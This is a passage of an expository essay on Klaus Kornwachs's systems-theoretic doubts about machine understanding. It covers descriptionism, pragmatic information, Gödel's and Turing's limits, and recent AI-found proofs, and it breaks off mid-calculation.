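# Klaus Kornwachs on the limits of machine intelligence and formalization

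## Who is Klaus Kornwachs, and which claims about machines does he doubt?

Klaus Kornwachs (born 1947) is a German physicist and philosopher of technology. He has written about systems theory, the concept of information, the ethics of engineering and, more recently, artificial intelligence and work. He doubts that a machine thinks or understands merely because it runs an algorithm. His reasons come from systems theory, the study of how parts make up a whole and how that whole interacts with its surroundings. He relies mainly on two ideas. The first, which he calls descriptionism, is that every formal model is somebody's selective description. The second is that cognition generates a kind of information that algorithms do not, called "pragmatic information".

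### Career

Kornwachs came to philosophy through the natural sciences. According to *Klaus Kornwachs*, a curriculum vitae on the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's website, he studied mathematics, physics and philosophy in Tübingen, Freiburg and Kaiserslautern from 1966 to 1973 and completed his diploma on a topic in molecular spectroscopy. He received his doctorate in Freiburg in 1976 for work on the analytic philosophy of language, which studies meaning with the tools of logic.

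From 1979 to 1992 he worked in Stuttgart for the Fraunhofer Society, Germany's large organisation for applied research. He began at its institute for production engineering and automation and moved in 1981 to the Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Engineering, where he eventually headed a department that studied which skills workers would need and what consequences new technologies would have. During these years he also taught cybernetics (the theory of control and feedback), simulation and model building, and later philosophy. His criticism of formal models therefore draws on experience of building them and teaching others to build them.

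In 1987 he completed his habilitation at the University of Stuttgart, the second thesis that qualifies a German academic for a professorship. It examined the connection between information and open systems, which exchange something with their environment. The following year he founded the German Society for Systems Research. He held the chair for philosophy of technology in Cottbus from 1992 to 2011. According to KIT, he also led the "Society and Technology" section of the Association of German Engineers (VDI) from 2001 to 2009.

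### From open systems to AI and work

His writings move slowly from the theory of systems towards particular technologies:

- 1983: a paper with Walter von Lucadou on reductionism and on how to link physics with psychology, which appears in the bibliography on Philosophie.ch's *Klaus Kornwachs*.
- 1984: an edited volume on openness, temporality and complexity.
- 1985: work with von Lucadou on pragmatic information, which *Weak Quantum Theory*, a later paper on complementarity in and beyond physics, cites together with an earlier text by Weizsäcker.
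- 1987: the habilitation thesis, *Offene Systeme und die Frage nach der Information* ("Open systems and the question of information").
- 1988: Kornwachs's *Cognition and Complementarity*, a chapter in a volume on nature, cognition and systems.
- 1996 and 1998: two papers on pragmatic information, the second of them about the emergence of meaning.
- 2004: Kornwachs's *System Ontology and Descriptionism*, on whether systems exist in the world or only in our descriptions.
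- 2010: Kornwachs's *Technologisches Wissen*, an edited volume on how technological knowledge arises and what structure it has.
- 2018: Kornwachs's *Wieviel Philosophie braucht die Ingenieurskunst?*, a lecture on how much philosophy engineering needs, with a part on the image of the human being that engineers hold.
- 2019: an article on responsibility for smart robots.
- 2021: Kornwachs's *Ist das Technik oder kann das weg?*, on whether a society can undo a technology once it has it.
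- 2023: Kornwachs's *KI und die Disruption der Arbeit*, a book on AI and work, which came out in English in December 2024 as *AI and the Reinvention of Work*.
- 2024: Kornwachs's *Positionen der Technikphilosophie*, a chapter on the positions that philosophers of technology can take towards AI.

Kornwachs's early work is only loosely connected to his late work. The systems papers have little to do with AI. In 2004 he mentions the field only in a footnote, to explain that he does not use the word "ontology" as computer scientists do. Twenty years later, his chapter on AI starts from the philosophy of the engineering sciences, the subject of his 2010 volume. Readers who want to know what his theory of systems and information implies for present-day machines therefore have to draw some of the conclusions themselves, and those conclusions are weaker evidence of his views than his own statements.

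### Three claims about machines

Arguments about AI often fail to separate three claims. If an insurance company uses a program to read damage reports, one person might say that the program judges them as accurately as an experienced clerk. Another might say that it understands them, including what a burst pipe is and why the family downstairs is upset. A third might say that such programs will change how insurers work, and eventually how everyone works.

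One of these claims can be true while another is false. The program might judge every report correctly without understanding any of them, unless understanding is just judging correctly, which is the point in dispute. The company can also replace half its clerks without anyone asking whether the software understands anything. Whether the clerks keep their jobs depends on the software's performance, its cost and what the managers decide.

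Kornwachs does not use this division himself, but it sorts his statements fairly well. He accepts that machines perform tasks. In 2024 he describes AI as a technology that in part already exists and in part is still to come. He adds that it can be seen as the *attempt* at a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, is used in nearly every branch of the economy. The word "attempt" leaves open whether it will succeed. He also takes capable machines for granted in his work on robots. The legal scholars Marie-Theres Tinnefeld and Benedikt Buchner summarise that work in an editorial, *Recht und Ethik im digitalen Zeitalter* (Tinnefeld and Buchner, 2019), writing that gaps in responsibility can open up, for instance when nobody can control a system any longer once it has started.

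He also accepts that AI will change society. The German title of his book on work contains the word "disruption", and the publisher describes the English edition as a book about fundamental change in working life. The publisher also presents the book's scenarios as possibilities rather than a forecast, so Kornwachs accepts that large changes are coming without committing to any one version of them.

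Kornwachs has doubts about whether machines can understand. In the 2024 chapter he writes that the philosophical questions about AI ultimately concern "die anthropologische Differenz zwischen Mensch und Maschine", the difference in kind between human and machine, and that philosophers will have to keep working on it. Taken alone, this sentence doesn't deny that machines understand, since a person could believe in such a difference and still grant a machine some understanding of damage reports. The older work on cognition and pragmatic information gives stronger grounds for his doubt.

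### Strong and weak AI

Kornwachs doubts the claim philosophers call strong AI, that a suitably programmed machine would really think and understand, and not only behave as if it did. Weak AI is the more modest claim that programs can imitate intelligent behaviour, which makes them useful as tools and as models for studying the mind. A supporter of weak AI would see the insurance program as a good imitation of a clerk, while a supporter of strong AI would say that the right program would know what a burst pipe is in the same sense that the clerk does.

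The American philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" in 1980, along with a thought experiment called the Chinese Room. *Muss der Mensch abdanken* ("Must man abdicate?") says the experiment is intended to prove that computers do not really understand language and that the Turing test is therefore meaningless. A machine passes that test if people who exchange written messages with it cannot tell it from a human being. Searle disputes the inference from behaviour to understanding, and a person can reject that inference while admiring the behaviour. Kornwachs takes this position, so he can accept weak AI in full and still doubt strong AI.

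German engineers were discussing a related but blunter claim when Kornwachs took up his chair. The VDI, the association in which he later led a section, published the report *Künstliche Intelligenz* by Cremers, Haberbeck and colleagues (1993). In it, Jürgen Seetzen, one of its editors, describes the supporters of "hard AI", who hold that AI will produce a full or even improved counterpart of the human being. This claim covers both performance and understanding. In the early 1990s a sceptic could reject both together because, as Seetzen remarks, AI had no particularly spectacular practical successes to show. His remark is long out of date. Machines now perform very well, so a sceptic has to defend the doubt about understanding separately.

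Seetzen, himself a sceptic, conceded that there is no simple logical proof that hard AI is impossible, because evolution did manage to produce human beings, if by a long and roundabout route. A sceptic therefore needs an argument about computation in particular, and cannot just point out that minds are remarkable. The concession does not show that a *program* can understand, since evolution did not write programs.

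### Formal systems and algorithms

AI starts with what philosophers call formalization, turning part of the world, or of our knowledge, into symbols and rules. According to Cremers and colleagues, researchers must describe aspects of human intelligence so that an artificial system can simulate them. The classical approach to AI went further and assumed that cognition is the manipulation of symbols according to rules, and that human biology is irrelevant. The editors regard connectionism, which simulates networks of nerve cells and led to today's neural networks, as only a change of method, because it keeps the premise that technical means can model mental processes.

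A formal system is a set of symbols, some starting sentences (axioms) and rules for mechanically deriving further sentences. In a tiny example, the symbols are I, + and =, and the only axiom is `I + I = II`. The first rule lets us add one stroke each to the first and last groups, and the second lets us add one stroke each to the middle and last groups. Applying the first rule to the axiom gives `II + I = III`, and applying the second rule to that gives `II + II = IIII`. No series of steps gives `I + I = III`. We read these lines as sums, but the rules mention only strokes, so someone who had never heard of numbers could check every derivation.

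An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that a machine can carry out without judgement, so it can't include an instruction like "season to taste". Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two given numbers is an algorithm. For 48 and 18, dividing 48 by 18 leaves a remainder of 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves nothing, so the answer is 6. The remainders get smaller each time, so the procedure must end.

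Neural networks also fall under the definition. When a language model produces a sentence, a computer multiplies and adds very many numbers in a prescribed order. The computer is following an algorithm, even though nobody wrote rules about burst pipes. So if a doubt about algorithms in general is sound, it applies to neural networks as well as to the rule-based programs of the 1980s.

### What Gödel and Turing proved

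Mathematicians can prove that formal systems and algorithms have limits. In *Grenzen der KI*, the philosopher Klaus Mainzer holds that the practical limits of today's computers and AI depend on the theoretical limits of digital computability. The best-known results about such limits are two theorems from the 1930s, which concern formal systems and programs, not minds.

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent formal system which is rich enough for arithmetic, and whose axioms a machine can check, leaves some arithmetical truths unprovable. "Consistent" means that the system never proves both a sentence and its negation. Every condition matters:

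- An inconsistent system of ordinary logic proves every sentence whatever, so it leaves nothing unprovable.
- If we simply declared all arithmetical truths to be axioms, nothing would be missing, but no machine could tell whether a given sentence was an axiom.
- A system that deals with the addition of whole numbers but not with multiplication can be complete, as Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929.

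Gödel assigns a number to every sentence and every derivation, so that statements about proofs become statements about numbers. He then constructs an arithmetical sentence, usually called G, which is true exactly if the system has no proof of G. If the system proved G, it could also prove by calculation that such a proof exists, which amounts to proving the negation of G. A consistent system cannot prove both, so it has no proof of G, and G is therefore true. If we add G as a new axiom, the enlarged system has another true sentence that it cannot prove.

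In its modern form, Alan Turing's 1936 result is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program eventually halts or runs for ever. The question is easy for many individual programs. Euclid's method always halts, for example, and a program that repeats one step endlessly never does. It is harder for a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and halts when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. That program halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is false, so a general test for halting would settle that conjecture, and many others, mechanically.

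The proof assumes that such a test exists and derives a contradiction. We use the test to write a program, D, which takes the text of any program as input and checks whether that program halts when given its own text. If the test returns yes, D loops forever. If it returns no, D halts. When we give D its own text, D therefore does the opposite of what the test predicts. This contradicts the assumption that the test is correct for every program, so no such test exists. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it does not identify a particular program whose behaviour must remain unknown forever.

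The two results are closely related. Suppose that a formal system with checkable axioms proved every arithmetical truth and no falsehoods. Arithmetic can express the sentence "this program halts", so for any program the system would prove either that sentence or its negation. A machine could then list all the derivations one by one until it found one of those two proofs. That would be a general test for halting, which Turing showed to be impossible. So any formal system with checkable axioms that proves no falsehoods must leave some arithmetical truths unproved, including a true sentence saying that a certain program never halts.

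## What does a formal model leave out?

Gödel's and Turing's theorems apply once someone has fixed the symbols and the rules. Kornwachs is more interested in an earlier step, when someone decides which parts of the world the symbols will stand for. He first presented *System Ontology and Descriptionism* at a 2001 Vienna conference in honour of Ludwig von Bertalanffy, the biologist who founded general system theory. Kornwachs does not apply the paper's argument to machines.

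### Are systems found or made?

Kornwachs starts from two opposed views of what a system is. System realists hold that systems exist whether or not anyone has a concept of them, while system nominalists hold that a system is only a description of some objects, processes and properties. Both views have a long history. Leibniz thought that God had designed the world as a system, so that its order belonged to the things themselves, whereas Descartes used the word for an ordered body of knowledge. In the twentieth century the sociologist Niklas Luhmann took the realist side and treated social systems as real things that follow their own laws.

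The choice between realism and nominalism affects what counts as an explanation. Emergence, for example, is the appearance of properties in a whole that its parts lack. A realist holds that a real system produces new properties that nobody could deduce from knowing the system. A nominalist holds that emergence depends on the level of investigation, and that we can often deduce the new property once we describe the system as part of a larger one. People who say that understanding "emerges" in a large neural network are talking like realists. A nominalist would look for a wider description from which the new ability could be predicted, perhaps one that includes the training texts and the people who wrote them.

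Kornwachs complains that realism leads researchers to ask what a system really is, which doesn't help them calculate whether it is stable or controllable. He says it also leads them to add entities such as the "life force" of older biology, which seem to explain more but predict nothing further. This is a good objection to the life force but a weaker one to realism, since a biologist can believe that cells are real systems without invoking a life force.

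He also rejects radical constructivism, which he associates with the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster. On this view, a model is justified only by our success in using it, and we learn nothing about reality from it. Kornwachs objects that people also act on their models, so a model is a prescription as well as a description. If success is the only test, nobody can separate the two, and we can only check calculations against other calculations. Suppose a bank's model rates a district as a bad risk. The bank stops lending there, shops close for lack of credit, and next year's figures confirm the rating. We need some test other than the model's success to find out whether the district was a bad risk before the bank stopped lending.

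It isn't obvious that descriptionism provides one. Kornwachs allows us to suppose that a reality exists independently of us, but says we know nothing about it until we observe and describe it, and that every observation relies on concepts from an earlier description. This is close to constructivism. The main difference is his insistence that we can discover things we didn't expect. He rejects a Kantian view of systems because it would let us observe only what our present concepts allow, which would make such discoveries impossible. If they are possible, we can also discover that a model is wrong, though he doesn't explain in detail how that happens.

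### The argument for a system author

Kornwachs calls his assumptions axioms, but they form an argument:

1. Modelling is a purposeful act. People model something to control it, to explain it or to forecast its behaviour.
2. Modelling always draws a line between what belongs to the system and what doesn't. This line is the system surface.
3. Where the line runs expresses an interest, because the modeller has found one area worth modelling and left another alone.
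4. So every system, understood as a description, has an author who pursues certain interests.

The third step is the least secure. Modellers often take a boundary from a textbook, or from whatever data they have, without caring about that particular boundary. Kornwachs could answer that keeping a boundary is also a decision. But then "interest" includes convenience, and the conclusion becomes harder to deny but less exciting. He does apply the idea very widely, saying that even physicists make a value-driven decision when they choose what to ignore.

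Engineers who are comfortable with the idea of real systems accept much of this. *Physical and Conceptual Systems*, a text from the International Council on Systems Engineering, states that what people observe depends on what they can measure and choose to measure, on their frame of reference and on the scale. It still treats physical systems as separate from conceptual systems, which are made of information or knowledge. So a person can accept that observation depends on the observer's choices and still be a realist about the things observed.

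The argument doesn't show that models are false, since a road map without trees can still have every road in the right place. It also doesn't show that something escapes *all* models, because what one model omits, another may include. Anyone who wants to prove that formal models cannot capture understanding has to identify something that all of them miss, and descriptionism alone doesn't do that.

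### One car, several boundaries

In a table of system surfaces, Kornwachs lists the instrument panel as a car's outer surface and the surface of the motor as its inner one. Sensors and the transmission of force connect the two. This description suits a driver, but for other purposes, such as calculating stopping distances (not his example), we would draw the system's boundary elsewhere.

| Purpose | Inside the boundary | Inputs | Output |
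|---|---|---|---|
| Test new brake pads | Car | Speed, pedal force, grip of the road | Braking distance |
| Decide where to ban parking near a school | Car and driver | Speed, grip of the road, moment a child appears | Total stopping distance |
| Forecast a city's exhaust emissions | All the cars in the city | Kilometres driven, fuel used, number of cold starts | Tonnes of exhaust gas |

At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers 13.9 metres each second. If the brakes slow it by 7 metres per second every second, it stops after 13.9² / (2 × 7), or about 14 metres. That is the brake engineer's answer, but a town planner has to include a driver who needs about a second to react. The car travels another 14 metres in that second, so the planner's answer is 28 metres. Both answers are correct, but a planner who used the engineer's figure would let people park too close to the crossing.

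Kornwachs's *System Surfaces* (2013) follows the systems theorist Mihajlo Mesarović in defining a system as a relation S between a set X of inputs and a set Y of outputs, written S ⊂ X × Y. For the brake engineer, X contains combinations of speed, pedal force and grip, Y contains stopping distances, and S contains the pairs that go together. Which pairs belong to S depends on the car and the road, but the author has to choose X and Y before anyone can list them.

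### Boundaries that seem to exist in nature

Kornwachs himself raises the obvious objection that no modeller put the skin on a person or the membrane around a cell. We observe some surfaces because a property such as colour changes as we cross a line. We learn about others through experience of what goes into a thing and what comes out.

Kornwachs replies that a description doesn't create such surfaces. We choose descriptions that follow the surfaces objects already have, because they are usually the easiest to work with. He adds that the mathematics is sometimes simpler if the boundary follows the model's function instead. For instance, a doctor modeling the blood sugar of a patient who has an automatic insulin pump will probably include the pump in the system, although it sits outside the skin.

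Kornwachs concedes a good deal in this reply. If objects have surfaces of their own, some descriptions fit them better than others, and the person describing them can't draw lines wherever they like. So in *System Surfaces* he presents descriptionism as a mediated position between realism and nominalism. The concession also means that a critic of AI can't dismiss a program's categories merely because somebody chose them, since that person may have chosen well.

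### Systems that change their own structure

Kornwachs makes a stronger claim about things that grow, decay or reorganise themselves. The usual theories of systems, including control theory, game theory and the theory of automata, all work with a state space, the set of states that a system can be in. In the theory of automata, two functions then describe the behaviour:

next state = δ(present state, input)

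output = λ(present state, input)

A vending machine that sells a drink for two euros and takes only one-euro coins needs just two states, "nothing paid" and "one euro paid". A coin moves it from the first state to the second with no output, and another coin moves it back and releases a drink. The machine's state changes with each coin, but the list of states and the two functions stay the same.

A tadpole is harder to describe this way. It has no legs at first, so a variable for the angle of its left knee has no value until the knee exists. In a note to *System Surfaces*, Kornwachs calls it astonishing that the usual descriptions cannot satisfactorily model growth and decay. Modellers would need sets that generate or destroy their own elements instead of picking them from an existing finite stock. He introduces the term "non-classical system" because changing objects and processes require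 new concepts.

His work on complexity suggests the same. He and Walter von Lucadou published a paper on complexity in 1975 and another on functional complexity and learning in 1978. According to *System Surfaces*, their later work, including a joint chapter of 1984, measures complexity by how strongly a system's structure depends on time. By this measure, a company of five people who swap jobs every week is complex, but a watch with three hundred parts is not, because the same wheels always drive each other. The better-known measure of Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin instead equates the complexity of a string of symbols with the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a long random string is complex even if it never changes.

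Ordinary formal models may be able to describe growth. Since 1968 biologists have simulated plants with rewriting rules that Aristid Lindenmayer invented. With the rules "replace A by AB" and "replace B by A", the symbol A becomes AB, then ABA, then ABAAB, and so on without end. These fixed rules produce new elements that nobody stored beforehand. Kornwachs could object that every new element is just another A or B, while a tadpole acquires new *kinds* of part. A modeller would then have to guess which variables will be needed to describe the animal later, which is difficult, but this doesn't prove that no adequate description exists.

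Whether a neural network is a classical system depends on what we count as part of it. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units influence each other. If the system is only the network that turns questions into answers, training changes its structure, so it is non-classical. If we count the weights as part of its state, one fixed rule governs all of training and the system is classical. We know this second description works for the network because engineers wrote the rule. We could try the same with a brain by counting the connections between nerve cells as part of its state. Nobody has written down such a rule for a brain, but this may only reflect how little we know about brains. To separate minds from machines with the idea of non-classical systems, someone would have to show that no such rule exists.

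### Do Gödel's and Turing's results limit machines more than people?

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem proves that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). If a machine could prove exactly the arithmetical sentences that a human mathematician can, some formal system F would have the same theorems, because the machine follows rules. If F is consistent, it does not prove its own Gödel sentence, G. But the mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. So the mathematician can establish something that the machine can't, which contradicts the assumption that they can prove the same sentences. Penrose concludes that the brain must use physical processes that no algorithm can simulate.

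The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam had already made in 1960, is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if F is consistent*, then G is true. F can prove that conditional too. To outdo the machine, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and F would be an enormous system that could prove everything a human can prove in arithmetic. People have been wrong about the consistency of much smaller systems. Gottlob Frege trusted his axioms for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in a 1902 letter to him.

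Penrose answers that mathematicians can see that their own methods are sound. But even if they are right to trust their methods, they may not recognise F as a description of those methods, and then they do not know which G to consider. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that no human mind can ever solve. He hoped the first was true, but he did not think his theorem settled which was.

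Turing also remarked in 1947 that the theorems don't cover machines that make mistakes. A language model runs on exact arithmetic, but the sentences it produces can contradict each other, as a person's can. Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, so it doesn't directly limit what such a model can assert. Turing's own result is that no machine can settle every halting question, but nobody has shown that people can settle them all either.

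In his 2004 paper *System Surfaces*, Kornwachs argues from Gödel that the gap between truth and provability restricts our descriptions of complex systems that need strong logics. This restriction applies to whoever works with the description, so it gives people no advantage over machines. The paper does not use the Lucas-Penrose argument, although its references include the German edition of Penrose's first book.

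Mainzer attributes the limits to digital computers, which work in discrete steps, and he expects other hardware to remove some of them. He cites a theoretical result that neural networks whose weights are arbitrary real numbers, with infinitely many decimal places, can do more than any Turing machine, and he recommends combining digital, analogue and quantum computing. But physical devices are noisy, and nobody has shown how one could use infinitely many decimals. Kornwachs's point about authors would still apply to such a machine, since someone would have to decide what its quantities stand for. Mainzer's claim that ChatGPT cannot do the simplest mathematics is out of date, as AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

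### Who is the author of a learning system?

Descriptionism fits the older, rule-based AI easily. Mainzer explains that engineers build an expert system by putting a specialist's knowledge into rules and translating the rules into a program. The people who chose the rules are the model's authors. In machine learning, nobody writes down most of the distinctions that the program uses, so the model seems to have no author. For example, a network trained on damage reports may come to contain a quantity that rises whenever water has come through a ceiling, though no engineer thought of such a variable.

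A trained network still has an author, at least in part, because people choose its data and training goal. In supervised learning, as Mainzer describes it, the designers know the desired output in advance, and an algorithm changes the weights until the actual output differs from it as little as possible. People also supplied the texts used to train ChatGPT. In the terms of Mesarović's definition, the designers choose X and Y and decide what counts as an error. Suppose an insurer uses the same reports to train one network to predict past payouts and another to predict which customers will appeal. The networks may well form different internal variables because the insurer has a different purpose for each.

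So Kornwachs's thesis holds for the boundary and the goal of a learning system, but it is wrong if it means that somebody chose every distinction inside the system. The designers may not know what those distinctions are. Mainzer calls the neural network a black box and warns that this makes it hard to trace causes, which we need to do when we ask who is responsible for a decision.

None of this shows that the network fails to understand the reports. People didn't choose their sense organs either, and a child learns to speak from other people's sentences. If inputs and goals from outside ruled out understanding, they would rule it out for us too. A defender of Kornwachs might say that a clerk, unlike the network, can become a system author by noticing that the claim form has no place for the family downstairs and adding one. But a language model can also suggest a new field for a form. Whether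 that makes it an author depends on whether it has interests of its own, as Kornwachs's authors do, and descriptionism has no account of what it takes to have an interest.

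## Why does he hold that computation is not understanding?

Kornwachs's second idea, about what a message does to the system that receives it, goes back to the biologist Ernst Ulrich von Weizsäcker, who proposed in 1974 that we measure information by its effect on the receiver. This "pragmatic information" requires both novelty and confirmation. A message has no effect if it is entirely new, because the receiver can't connect it with anything, or if it only confirms what the receiver already knows.

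### One notice, three readers

Suppose a landlord in Germany pins up a notice that the water will be off tomorrow from nine until noon. The caretaker arranged the repair himself, so he learns nothing from it. A guest who can't read German walks past. A tenant reads it and fills two buckets. The notice has pragmatic information only for the tenant, who can read it and didn't know about the repair.

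The standard measure of information, which Claude Shannon published in 1948, doesn't capture this difference. It assigns log₂(1/p) bits to a message with probability p. If the landlord uses eight standard notices equally often, each carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits, whoever reads it. We could allow for what people already know, which would give the caretaker 0 bits, but the guest and the tenant would still get 3 bits each. Shannon left out meaning and effect on purpose, because a telephone line has to transmit messages accurately whether or not they make sense.

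Kornwachs gives his own version in *Zur Systemtheorie des Lesens und Schreibens* ("On the systems theory of reading and writing"), an article in the Leibniz-Sozietät's *Leibniz Online* (2022). He looks for novelty and confirmation in the receiver's reaction, as the sender observes it. If the tenant carries on as usual, she confirms what the landlord already knew about her, and the pragmatic information is zero. If she behaves completely at random, everything she does surprises him, but he can't conclude that she understood the notice, so it is zero again. In the simplest version, novelty E and confirmation B are numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

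PI = E · B = (1 − B) · B

This product is 0 at both ends and reaches its maximum of 1/4 when B is 1/2. Kornwachs calls the result trivial because it follows from the assumption that E and B add up to 1. His general formula contains a function F that he leaves for others to determine, so nobody can yet use it to calculate the pragmatic information in a real message. He regrets that hardly anyone has pursued this kind of work since the 1990s, although the journal *Mind and Matter* devoted a special issue to it, *Pragmatic Information* (2006).

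He also holds that it makes no sense to say a message contained pragmatic information before anyone received it. We can tell only afterwards, from the receiver's reaction, how much it had.

### The argument of 1988

Kornwachs applied the concept to AI in *Cognition and Complementarity*. His abstract contains the premises of two arguments. One is about pragmatic information:

1. Cognitive processes are able to generate pragmatic information.
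2. Algorithm-like processes are not.
3. So algorithm-like processes are not cognitive.

The other is about complementarity, a relation between two descriptions that we need together but cannot both make fully exact:

1. Cognitive processes have complementary aspects, such as behaviour and structure.
2. AI procedures "are believed to remain" in the classical domain, where such relations do not occur.
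3. So AI procedures are not cognitive.

Both arguments are valid if a process *must* have the feature in question to count as cognitive. In 2022 Kornwachs described understanding as a cognitive process in which someone integrates information into knowledge they already have. So if algorithms are not cognitive, they do not understand anything, and strong AI is false.

A natural reason to accept that algorithms generate no pragmatic information is that the rules and the input already determine the output, so running the program adds nothing. Kornwachs similarly writes that a computer stays stable while it processes data, which it only stores, transmits and rearranges. Cognitive systems, by contrast, can inform themselves. They condense what they know, extend it and put pieces of it into new contexts, and he suggests we could call this thinking.

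But a result that follows from the rules can still be new to the person who receives it. Every theorem of geometry follows from the axioms, yet people learn something when they see a proof. Since Kornwachs measures pragmatic information by its effect on the receiver, whether the sender worked mechanically shouldn't matter.

### Is the likeness to quantum mechanics shown?

The model for complementarity is quantum mechanics. A particle's position and momentum cannot both be exact, and physicists can calculate the limit. If Δx and Δp are the spreads of the two quantities, then

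Δx · Δp ≥ ħ/2

where ħ is a constant of nature. Halving the smallest possible spread in position doubles the smallest possible spread in momentum.

Kornwachs names three pairs that he thinks resemble this one:

- **Behaviour and structure**, or what a system does and how its parts connect. Niels Bohr gave a related example in 1932, when he argued that a biologist who traced the role of every atom in an animal would kill it.
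- **Autonomy and reliability.** A hospital that lets nurses depart from the treatment plan may cope better with emergencies, but it can't predict exactly what they will do.
- **Novelty and confirmation.** The more a message departs from what we know, the less we have to connect it with.

In 1988 he offered the likeness to quantum mechanics as a hypothesis and developed a short formalism to demonstrate it for behaviour and structure. The 2022 article contains a formalism for the same pair. It describes behaviour V by the two functions from the theory of automata, which give a system's next state and its output. It describes structure S by a table with a 1 wherever one part connects to another and a 0 wherever it doesn't. A message can change either of them. Kornwachs then supposes that the order in which we combine the two changes makes a difference:

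ΔV ∘ ΔS ≠ ΔS ∘ ΔV

He labels this a hypothesis and assumes the same about novelty and confirmation. In quantum mechanics, physicists know by how much the two orders differ (xp − px = iħ) and derive the limit on exactness from that. Kornwachs gives neither the difference nor a limit, so the analogy was still a conjecture 34 years after the original chapter.

Even if the conjecture is true, it might not separate minds from computers. Order matters in many ordinary operations. If we double 3 and then add 1, we get 7, but if we add 1 first and then double, we get 8. One of Kornwachs's own examples is multiplying quaternions, four-part numbers that programmers use on ordinary computers to rotate objects in video games. He needs the stronger claim that behaviour and structure can't both have exact values at once.

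Kornwachs points out that we can sometimes calculate a system's behaviour from its structure, but can't simply infer the structure from the behaviour. This is also true of simple circuits. A circuit for "not both A and B" behaves exactly like one for "not A, or not B", although the parts are different. But this isn't complementarity, because an engineer who opens the case can still know both the structure and the behaviour exactly.

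His comparison with physical units doesn't help much either. In physics, position times momentum has the dimension of "action". The German term, *Wirkung*, is also the everyday word for "effect". Kornwachs suggests that pragmatic information could have this dimension too, but if novelty and confirmation run from 0 to 1, their product is a dimensionless number.

His belief that AI is classical is easier to defend. Engineers can copy all the weights of a neural network and record every intermediate value while it runs without changing its answer, which nobody can do with a brain. But if a scanner could record everything in a patient's brain without disturbing it, it would be odd to conclude that she had stopped understanding her doctor. Kornwachs could reply that such a scanner is impossible in principle, but he would need the limit he hasn't derived to show that.

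### Only the programs of the 1980s?

The AI programs of 1988 mostly followed rules that people had written. Kornwachs's premise about "algorithm-like processes" also covers neural networks, but his reasons for it fit the older programs better.

Kornwachs's remark that the computer stays stable usually holds while a language model answers a question, but not during training, when its weights change. He does mention neural networks as a case in which we might observe a change of structure, but only "real, dedicated" networks, not those that a digital computer simulates. Nearly all of today's networks run on digital chips, so this condition excludes them. The condition is hard to reconcile with the rest of his theory. If effects are what count, two networks that change in the same way should count equally, whatever their material. He also writes that the dynamics of symbols does not depend on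 the physical carrier.

In another footnote he says that a computer that acquired new behaviour of the relevant kind would be building new algorithms and so programming itself. Strictly speaking, he adds, nobody has achieved this with conventional computers, because adaptive programs only draw on a finite stock of given alternatives. Since then, AI has found algorithms that people had looked for in vain. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes a preprint by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song on connecting all the points of a network using links with the lowest total weight. Their method makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Finding such a method had been an open problem for decades. Khanna and his colleagues write that the main ideas came entirely from AI. The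 model didn't install the new algorithm in itself, so Kornwachs's claim may survive in its narrowest form. But a finite stock of alternatives no longer looks like much of a restriction, since a language model chooses from a fixed list of word fragments much as a novelist chooses from an alphabet.

A machine can also easily fall outside the classical domain. Kornwachs requires a classical system to have definite states, to be predictable, and to have later states that are determined by earlier ones. He notes that we can always work out a computer's next state unless it contains a random generator. Language models usually choose their words with the help of random numbers, and engineers can take those numbers from physical noise. The model's earlier states then no longer determine what it writes. This doesn't give the model understanding, but it does mean that Kornwachs can't rule machines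 out on the grounds that AI is classical. He would have to say which kind of non-classical behaviour matters.

By 2022 he had become more cautious. He writes in a footnote that machines "presumably" cannot do what we mean by thinking in philosophy and psychology, and he leaves open which systems are capable of cognition. He now applies pragmatic information to machines as well, but says that mental systems "understand" information while machines show an "adequate reaction". *Pragmatic Information as a Unifying Biological Concept* uses the concept to separate living systems from artefacts, as part of a case against strong AI. Kornwachs's later definition doesn't make that distinction, so he needs some other reason not to say that machines understand.

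### A proof that nobody had found

In *Pragmatic Information and the Emergence of Meaning* (1998), Kornwachs asked how we can tell that a sentence or event is meaningful in its context, how we can observe effects in the real world, and how we can relate the meaning to the effects. He uses "sentence" broadly enough to include strings of DNA. AI-generated mathematics is a good test case for these questions because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, though applying them there is not his idea.

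On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that we can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, they are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For larger tables, both are sums of a rapidly growing number of products. The determinant has a shortcut that uses a number of additions and multiplications that grows only like a fixed power of the table's size n. The AI systems proved that the permanent has no such shortcut. According to Aaronson, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations it requires grows at least as fast as exp(c · (log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c. This eventually exceeds any fixed power nᵏ, which equals exp(k · log n), because (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log n.

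In Weizsäcker's terms, the result combines novelty with confirmation. Nobody had been able to prove it, but it confirmed a conjecture. Both proofs also end with diagonalization, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". Turing used it when he fed the program D its own text.

The proofs also had an effect. Aaronson raised his confidence in the related conjecture P ≠ NP, that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check, from 95 to 96 per cent. He had earlier lowered it from 97 to 95 per cent, after AI systems refuted another conjecture. *Towards a Theory of Pragmatic Information* (2024) offers a way to measure such changes. If a message changes the probabilities of the possible outcomes from p to q, its pragmatic information is the sum of q · log₂(q/p) over all outcomes. For the rise to 96 per cent, that is

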